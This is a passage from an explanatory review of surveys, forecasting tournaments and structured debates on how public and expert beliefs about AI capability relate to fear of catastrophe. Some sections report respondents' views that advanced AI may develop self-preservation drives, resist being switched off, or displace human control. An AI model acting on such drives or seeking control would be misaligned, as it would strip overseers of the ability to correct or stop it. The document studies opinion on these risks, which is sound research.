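A comparison across statements, rather than across people, showed no clear relationship in either group between how likely a development seemed and how dangerous it seemed. The public thought AI was about as likely to diagnose patients as to destroy many jobs, but gave the job losses more than twice the risk rating.

Expecting the developments was more closely linked to seeing them as useful, at least among the experts, for whom the correlation was 0.40. For the public it was 0.14, so people who expected more of AI saw slightly more risk and slightly more benefit. These two tendencies roughly cancelled out, and expected likelihood had almost no correlation (0.04) with the public's overall value ratings.

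These correlations don't measure how beliefs about AI's capabilities affect fear of catastrophe. "Creates many jobs" and "divides society" describe effects on people, and AI could have either effect without becoming much more capable. The risk ratings are also hard to interpret. The experts rated AI that destroys humanity as less risky to them personally than AI that divides society. Presumably many of them thought extinction would not happen and so rated the risk low, while others rated how bad it would be if it did. The first kind of answer already includes likelihood, so some of the correlation between the two ratings may come from how people read the question.

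### How risk and benefit combine

Perceived risk and benefit predicted value much better than expected likelihood did. Brauner and colleagues fitted an equation for each group, using each person's average ratings on the scale from −100 to +100:

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

If two members of the public see equal benefit in AI but one rates its risk 20 points higher, the equation predicts that person's value rating will be about 7 points lower. For two experts, the difference would be about 4 points. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts. The equations explain 82% of the variation in value ratings among the public and 55% among the experts.

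The experts viewed AI more favourably than the public did, with an average of −4 against −20, because the two groups differed in how risky and how useful they thought AI was. Brauner and colleagues emphasise that the experts give risk less weight, but this does not explain the gap. Applying the public's equation to the experts' average ratings of risk and benefit gives a value of about zero, slightly better than the experts' actual average. The difference in weights also nearly disappears when statements are the unit of comparison, with a risk coefficient of −0.48 for the experts and −0.50 for the public.

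Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see much less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. Psychologists attribute this pattern to the affect heuristic, in which people judge both by one overall feeling. The correlation among experts was only −0.30, so an expert was somewhat more likely than a member of the public to regard AI as both very useful and very dangerous, a combination common among people who worry about catastrophe.

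### Arrival dates and fear of extinction

Most of the developments in the German study are far from catastrophic. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, asked Americans directly about advanced AI and extinction in its survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). It surveyed 1,169 adults between April and June 2023 and another 1,099 in June and July.

In Sentience Institute polling, the median respondent expected AGI in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Some 48% of respondents were concerned that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 52% were concerned about the possibility that it would. The institute's summaries report the forecasts and concerns separately, so they don't show whether the people who expected superintelligence soonest were also the most afraid. Other researchers could check this in the published raw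 data wherever the same respondents answered both questions.

The dates are hard to interpret because the Institute deliberately left the terms undefined. Respondents put AGI three years before human-level AI, although researchers generally use "AGI" for systems at least as capable as people. Many respondents were probably guessing the meanings from the words. By contrast, 72% of the Swedes said AI would never lead to machines that do all jobs as well as humans. They had read a description of such machines and could choose "never" as an answer.

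Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI down, but 37% opposed it when asked whether they opposed it, which adds up to more than 100%. The same tendency could have inflated the share who said they were concerned about extinction.

People also seem more likely to name AI as a cause of human extinction when a survey lists it as an option. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. When the pollster YouGov offered a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% picked AI, even though people in that poll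 tended to choose fewer causes overall. Rethink Priorities suggests that AI may not occur to people until they see it listed, or that they may think it looks silly to write down.

These figures are far below the 73% of Americans who were concerned in September 2026 about a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The surveys differ in country and date, but also in what they asked people to do. A person can say they are concerned about AI when a pollster raises it and still not place it among the three most likely ways for humanity to end.

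### Who is more concerned

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 about eight possible outcomes of AI. Respondents rated their concern about each from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.45. Fake photos and audio clips meant to influence an election worried them most, with nearly 40% "extremely concerned". Robots that provide health care or look after the elderly worried them least.

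Palm and colleagues then estimated how concern varied with each of several characteristics, holding the others constant. People who used a tool such as ChatGPT were 0.26 points less concerned than those who didn't, and women were 0.27 points more concerned than men. More religious people were also more concerned. Concern did not differ by party or education.

General attitudes to technology made a bigger difference. People rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications. Each additional point of agreement went with 0.22 points more concern, an expected difference of 1.3 points between people at opposite ends of the scale. People who agreed most strongly that science solves problems rather than creating new ones were expected to be about one point less concerned than those who disagreed most strongly.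 The first result is partly circular, because wanting scientists to be more careful before they release AI is close to being concerned about it.

Chatbot use was associated with much more support for further AI development (0.86 points on a seven-point scale) but only slightly less concern about AI. Users may have learned from experience that AI is useful and not especially frightening, or they may have tried chatbots because they already liked AI.

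Knowledge of AI appears to matter less to people's concern than use of it. *Study Report*, by Travis M. on the website Clearer Thinking, describes a survey of 403 Americans in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 issues from 0 to 4, and their average rating had no detectable relationship with how much they said they knew about AI. Almost nobody claimed to know nothing about AI and only ten people claimed to be experts, so the finding applies to those in between.

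In Sweden, people who rated their knowledge of AI highly had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but their odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents were not significantly higher. They were therefore more likely to think AI would change the world, but not clearly more likely to think the change would be good.

Participants in Clearer Thinking's survey were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 issues, although the average participant was at least "somewhat concerned" about it. People who worried about one issue tended to worry about the rest, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Some of the concern people report about superintelligence is therefore a general unease about AI that would show up equally in a question about plagiarism or deepfakes.

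Travis M. also tested whether more information would raise concern. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read only a one-sentence definition of each issue. The others also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, that description asked them to imagine a billion AIs, each smarter than any human, and said that such a system could end all life on Earth. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, which could be due to chance, though a test on 403 people might have missed a real effect of that size. The average covers all 16 issues, so it does not show how people reacted to the superintelligence description alone.

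Differences between men and women depend on the question. Women were slightly more concerned than men in both American surveys. But Swedish men had about 1.5 times women's odds of being ambivalents rather than optimists, and British men were, if anything, slightly more likely than women to name AI as a cause of extinction. Women may worry more about AI in general without being more inclined to expect a disaster. Age differences also vary between polls. People under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 in the October 2026 poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), but a poll three weeks earlier found that views did not closely follow age.

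### What could produce the correlations

A direct test would compare worry among people who do and do not expect smarter-than-human AI. The closest result from 2026, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), is about jobs. People who thought AI was poised to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, cites an international study in which people who saw AI as a threat to employment had more negative attitudes to it.

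Worry about AI could shape people's beliefs about what it can do, as well as result from them. Someone who already dislikes AI may find it easier to believe that it will take millions of jobs, because the prediction justifies the dislike. Brauner and colleagues interpret their correlation this way, suggesting that people who see AI as risky or beneficial are more likely to believe that the developments will happen.

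People's expectations of AI and their worry about it could also share a cause, such as distrust of institutions, which might make people expect the worst of AI companies and worry more in general. In a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults, reported in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately, and this group was especially likely to expect job losses.

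This can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that 100 people distrust institutions and 100 trust them. Among the distrustful, 80% expect mass unemployment and 80% are worried about AI. Among the trusting, both figures are 40%. Suppose also that within each group, people who expect unemployment are no more likely to be worried than those who do not. Yet in the whole sample, 67% of those who expect unemployment are worried, compared with 50% of those who do not. A pollster who did not ask about trust might attribute this 17-point gap to beliefs about what AI will do.

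The public's near-zero correlation between expected likelihood and value could also hide opposing effects. For example, if a new ability reassured people who expect AI to protect humanity and frightened those who expect the opposite, average worry might hardly change.

In the AIMS surveys, Americans saw AI as more of a threat in 2023 than in 2021, and they expected sentient AI sooner. But each wave had different respondents, so it is impossible to tell whether the people who came to expect it sooner were the ones who became more afraid.

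## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers know much more than the public about how AI systems work, so surveys of them can show whether well-informed people who expect AI to become more capable also fear it more. This knowledge does not make them experts on what future systems will do or how society will cope with them.

The longest-running surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, put almost the same questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported 2,778 replies to the 2023 survey, which went to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The response rate fell from 15%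 in 2023 to 10% in 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.

### Arrival dates and risk estimates

The surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts combines the answers into one forecast and reports the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing under that forecast. In 2016 that year was 45 years away, in 2061. By the end of 2024 it was 18 years away, in 2042.

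AI Impacts also asks how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The table shows the median answer next to the date for HLMI.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

Between 2016 and 2023, the expected date came 14 years closer, but the median risk estimate was 5% in both surveys, though the 2016 question was slightly different. Most of that shift in the date came between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the median risk estimate was 5% in both of those years too. The median risk estimate doubled in the next survey, when the expected date moved by only five years.

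People tend to answer in round numbers, though, so many could raise their estimates while the median stayed at 5%, and a few more increases could then move it to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3% between 2023 and 2024. Each survey also reached different people, and AI Impacts expanded its sample from two publication venues to six in 2023.

The risk question has no deadline, so researchers who were already sure that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive eventually need not raise their risk estimates if they come to expect it sooner. An earlier arrival affects their estimates only if it changes the risk they assign given that HLMI arrives, for example because people will have less time to solve safety problems.

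A better test would check whether the individuals who expect HLMI soonest also give the highest risk estimates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where Grace answers questions about her methods, the closest comparison is between groups. In 2023, respondents who studied for their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than the sample as a whole, and their median risk estimate was higher. This fits the idea that shorter timelines go with greater fear, but the groups may differ in many other ways, and the averages do not show whether the same individuals held both views.

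An October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews suggests a weaker link between expecting AGI soon and worrying about catastrophe. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought that AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is easier than doing every task better. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar loss of power. Most of the Cybernews sample thought AGI was here or close, yet their risk estimates do not look higher than those in the AI Impacts survey. However, the two surveys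 asked different questions, and 103 people are too few for a precise comparison.

AI Impacts also asks every respondent to assume that HLMI will exist and to say how likely its long-run effect is to be "extremely bad" (e.g. human extinction). The median answer to this conditional question in 2023 was again 5%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

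Researchers' estimates differ far more from one another than the median estimate has changed since 2016. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that the 25th percentile of the December 2024 answers was 1% and the 75th was 25%. He concludes that the field has no consensus for outsiders to rely on.

### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. In the 2024 survey, however, the 50% date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. This gap of 56 years was down from 69 years in the 2023 survey, when the date for all occupations was 2116, and from more than a century in the 2022 survey, when it was 2164.

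AI Impacts chooses at random who receives which questions, so the two questions did not go to different kinds of people. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expect humanity to have AI that does everything better than people and leave it mostly unused for generations. He noted that AI would also be doing the AI research during that time.

AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but suggests that the definitions and the form of the questions explain part of it. Respondents may think of a task as a technical problem but of an occupation as something that also involves customers, laws and trust. If so, their forecasts for occupations are partly forecasts of how fast society will adopt AI, even though both questions are about feasibility.

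AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers and reporting a range instead of a single year. By that method, the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects the field's uncertainty better than the single year 2047 does.

This wording effect also makes it harder to link researchers' beliefs about capabilities to their concern about risk. If changing one word can move the expected date by half a century, researchers may not have settled timelines on which to base their risk estimates. A study that divided researchers into groups with short and long timelines could put the same person in either group, depending on which question it used.

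### Researchers' other worries

Researchers who give a substantial probability to catastrophe do not necessarily want slower progress. AI Impacts asked in 2024 which pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about the future. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A much larger share, 72%, wanted more safety research.

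More of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts were concerned about false information and manipulation than about catastrophe. Asked about scenarios for the next 30 years, 83% said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Researchers name extreme scenarios even less often when they have to think of a worry themselves. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers that included an open question about their greatest worry. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. The 3% figure cannot establish RAI UK's conclusion that researchers are not concerned, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still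 worry more about a harm that seems almost certain.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that perceives and feels things from its own point of view. The two groups' forecasts of when such AI would exist did not differ significantly. But 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought it would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience. Immediate government regulation of such AI had the support of 66% of the public and 41% of researchers.

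The public and AI researchers had similar expectations about AI with subjective experience but saw different amounts of danger in it, possibly because they imagined different systems. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, while most researchers did not. Many members of the public may therefore assume that an AI with subjective experience would also be more capable.

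### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Several researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that its questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen, what the AI could do or when it would be able to do it.

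The main question mentions only "future AI advances", which makes it hard to tell how capability beliefs affect risk estimates. One respondent may imagine slightly better chatbots and another a superintelligence, yet both could answer 5%, the first because weak AI seems almost harmless and the second because strong AI seems controllable. The question that assumes HLMI avoids some of this ambiguity, but not every researcher accepts that HLMI will ever exist. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to such questions because he thought almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion, and he declined to take part after reading them.

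Grace concedes part of van Erven's objection. She says it is unclear what outcomes respondents have in mind, and that they may assign only a small share of the probability to literal extinction. She defends asking anyway because people have often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, and even rough guesses can refute that claim.

Experts can still give high probabilities of catastrophe when the question is clear and specific. Noetel asked about specific risks and set a threshold for catastrophe. The experts gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even assuming that companies and governments take practical precautions. Dangerous AI capabilities are among the five, as are weapons and cyberattacks, but so are environmental harm and unemployment. The threshold was far below extinction, so these answers do not support AI Impacts'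 estimates.

The other main objection is that respondents select themselves. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that prioritises existential risk from AI, and critics suspect that this attracts worried respondents or shapes the questions. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that those who answer are more junior or keener to be heard. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out AI ethics conferences.

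Grace replies that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. In her worst case, the least worried 5% left early and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the figure now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

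Her strongest evidence comes from a question AI Impacts asked about how much respondents had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than people. Only 10.3% said it was a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the full sample. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote their fears about it.

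This answers the charge of bias but weakens the case for treating the figure as expert judgment. Some of the respondents behind the 5% figure could not remember ever thinking about the question. For them, 5% may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Dietterich doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis, and Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough and often inconsistent.

None of these checks covers the 85% who did not reply. In the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a critic suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each, twice what AI Impacts paid, to raise the response rate. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how large the critic thought the bias might be. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. If such people were twice as likely as others to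 reply, the true share among everyone invited would still be about 34%.

Heavy self-selection can produce far higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees of a Harvard event on the subject, asked a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the event began, gave a median estimate of about 50%. The adapted wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference from the researchers' 5%.

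Selection can also skew the capability beliefs that surveys measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, who would probably give earlier dates. But AI Impacts thinks its own sample underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it samples. In interviews reported in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about half. The interviewers found their subjects largely through their own contacts, so the interviews do not show what most staff think.

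### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

The AI Impacts surveys show how much researchers disagree but give little evidence of why. Field looked for the reasons in his survey of 111 experts. They rated their agreement with nine statements, which he based on common objections to AI safety from 42 earlier interviews with researchers. He recruited most respondents from authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and added doctoral students, some of his LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship he was working on. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and only 9%, or about ten people at most, were safety researchers.

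The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others tended to think both that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People with the tool view also wanted to build AGI sooner.

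Field grouped opinions, unlike Fors Connolly and colleagues, who sorted the Swedes themselves into camps. Many experts may therefore hold some opinions from each cluster. Field's diagram includes only the statements with the strongest correlations, which makes the division look neater than it is. Overall, 37% of his respondents agreed that AI would be a tool without goals, 35% that people could always turn it off and 51% that drives for self-preservation would emerge.

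None of these statements is about how well AI will perform a task. An expert could expect AI to surpass every human scientist and still regard it as a tool. The clusters therefore suggest that experts' concern depends partly on what kind of thing they think advanced AI will be, as well as how capable they expect it to become.

Beliefs about capability were still related to concern, however. Safety researchers were more inclined than academics to think that existing methods could produce AGI, with average ratings of 3.57 and 2.40 out of 5. They were also much less inclined to call the risks overstated (1.57 against 3.27). But people choose safety research because they are worried, and there were so few safety researchers that one or two different answers would have shifted their averages noticeably. Agreement with Field's most direct statement about timelines, that AGI is "too far away to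 be worth worrying about", correlated strongly with other beliefs. Some correlation with concern was inevitable, because the statement covers both how far away AGI is and whether it is worth worrying about.

### Familiarity with safety research

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. This tendency could make an AI dangerous even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. Another was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors.

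| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

(Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

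Many AI experts don't know the vocabulary of AI safety, but 43% of those surveyed were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning. Experts in a large field often don't know the terms used in other parts of it.

Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Of the experts familiar with the term, 29% thought that future AI would be a tool without its own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. If "familiar" means the 21% who knew it well or fairly well, the first group has about 23 people and the gap amounts to roughly three of them, which chance could easily produce. The difference for scalable oversight was larger. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off,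 compared with 41% of the others.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than rejecting it, but his data give some reasons for doubt. Half of the experts agreed that AI would develop drives for self-preservation, although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, so at least 14% of the sample accepted a central part of the idea without knowing its name. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that these respondents are concerned because they don't know enough about how AI works.

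### Whether knowledge changes opinion

The correlation could also arise because worried people seek out safety research. Coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, is a term most engineers don't encounter at work. Someone who knows it has probably looked for such ideas or has friends who discuss them. The safety researchers in Field's sample know the terms from their work, and they may account for much of the correlation. Recalculating the correlation without them would help show whether knowledge matters among other experts.

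The much larger AI Impacts sample suggests that exposure to the subject makes little difference to risk estimates. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the impact of machines smarter than people gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had thought less. Any difference could arise because thinking about the subject raises concern or because concerned people think about it more. Thinking about the subject is also a cruder measure of exposure than knowing a particular argument, since a person can think about AI for years without reading the safety literature.

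To test the effect of arguments more directly, Field gave each respondent one of four short readings, chosen at random. Three warned of danger. One was by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why AI might not share human goals. Another was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner uses past trends to forecast very capable AI within a few years. The fourth reading, a WIRED article about AI, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

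No reading changed respondents' opinions by a statistically significant amount, not even Russell's text, which they found the most convincing. Concern rose slightly overall, and respondents reacted to Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario much as they did to the WIRED article.

Some respondents' written objections were about capability forecasts. One compared a reading's prediction of rapid improvement to older claims that computers would match human intelligence once they had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Another said that no scientist should extend a trend line into the future in that way. A reader who rejects the forecast has no reason to be persuaded by a warning that depends on it.

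Field suggests that experts' worldviews are robust and that people may become defensive when someone challenges their views. His experiment was too small to establish this. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The readings also took less than five minutes, and an expert who has thought about AI for years might need more than that to change their mind. A stronger test would randomly assign several hundred researchers to spend some weeks studying either the safety literature or something else, and ask for their risk estimates again months later.

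## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

Forecasting tournaments and structured debates give people weeks or months to consider arguments and opponents to debate, whereas Field gave his experts less than five minutes with an argument and nobody to argue against. Participants also estimate the probabilities of both specific AI capabilities and catastrophe, so researchers can check how much of their disagreement about risk comes from disagreement about capability.

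### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters worked through it in four stages. Some were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. The others were specialists, including AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and people who studied existential risk at think tanks. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

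The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion.

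The two groups disagreed much less about what AI would soon be able to do than about the probability of extinction, where their estimates differed by a factor of eight. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for nuclear and biological extinction, although the difference was largest for AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that who enters the field may be part of the reason. People in the tournament who expected one kind of catastrophe tended to expect the others, and someone who is too pessimistic about catastrophes in general may be more likely to become an expert on them. Their work will not necessarily correct this pessimism, since catastrophes are rare. The tournament cannot test this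 explanation, because experts could also have become pessimistic from what they learned. General pessimism would also explain experts' higher probabilities across all three risks better than it explains the extra gap for AI.

Other critics thought the participants had not argued enough. Scott Alexander suspected that many had never properly encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb it. One participant wrote that his team commented and messaged less as the tournament went on. The institute ran its 2023 debate partly to find out whether more engagement would bring the two sides closer to agreement.

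### Eight weeks of argument

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports the debate in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes how the researchers chose the two sides. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. For the worried side, the researchers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and looked for safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom they expected to put the risk above 10%.

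The size of the gap between the groups therefore results from the design. The debate can show why people at two extremes disagree, but not how common either view is or what people in the middle think.

The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. All participants argued in an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

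| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move towards the other side. Five of them raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs. On the worried side, all six people who moved lowered their estimates, but little of this movement came from the debate. Three said that policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, a fifth had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover short of existential catastrophe, and the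 sixth gave no reason.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. In a closing survey, participants wrote the best arguments for each side, and their summaries of their opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents had written. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the worried side's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission is significant because the sceptics' own leading argument was the reverse, that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

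### Agreement about powerful AI

In a survey, the two sides gave almost the same chance, 90% and 88%, that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If all of the risk comes through powerful AI, the conditional risk is the total risk divided by that chance:

Sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

Worried participants: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

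These figures are rough, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. In the same survey, for example, the sceptics' medians for the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI in three successive periods add up to about 40%, but their median for the whole thousand years was 30%. An error of that size is very small compared with a roughly 170-fold difference.

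Belief in powerful AI, as the survey defined it, explains none of the gap. The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% probability. If they had shared the other side's conditional risk of 23%, they would have had to lower that probability to about 0.5% to reach their overall risk estimate of 0.12%.

Part of the gap comes from how hard it would be to kill everyone. Several sceptics stressed that some people would survive almost any disaster, and the two sides were closer when asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, a 32-fold difference.

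### Disagreement about what comes after powerful AI

People can expect AI to beat humans at most cognitive work and still think it will be far from controlling the world. The researchers asked participants when, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

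The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. AI might take over most tasks but still need people for a long tail of important ones, as had happened with self-driving cars. Robots might develop more slowly than software, and training data might run out. Society might also decide against using powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% on the other side.

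These differences make capability part of the explanation again, because the main question covered only the period up to 2100. One sceptic said they would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd century or later. The same pattern appears in the survey of bad outcomes, which counted extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in average well-being. The worried group put most of the probability before 2100.

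| Severely bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The researchers did not ask for the probability of displacement by 2100, so estimating how much of the gap in existential risk forecasts could come from beliefs about capabilities requires invented numbers. Suppose the median sceptic would have said 10% and the median worried participant 80%, and that all the risk comes after displacement. The risk conditional on displacement would then be 1.2% for the sceptic and 25% for the worried participant, a 21-fold difference, compared with 170-fold for the unconditional forecasts. On these numbers, different expectations about advanced AI explain a good deal of the gap, but the two sides still disagree sharply about what would happen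 after displacement.

Even that may overstate the role of capability, because displacement concerns who holds power. In Growiec and Prettner's scheme, displacement would cover both the arrival of transformative AI and its takeover of society's main decisions. A sceptic who expects extremely capable AI to stay under human control would give a late date or say "never", and that answer would reflect an opinion about control rather than capability.

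Participants also forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070, which would probably require very capable AI. The median worried participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. The highest forecast among sceptics was 11.2% and the lowest among worried participants was 15%, so the two groups' forecasts did not overlap.

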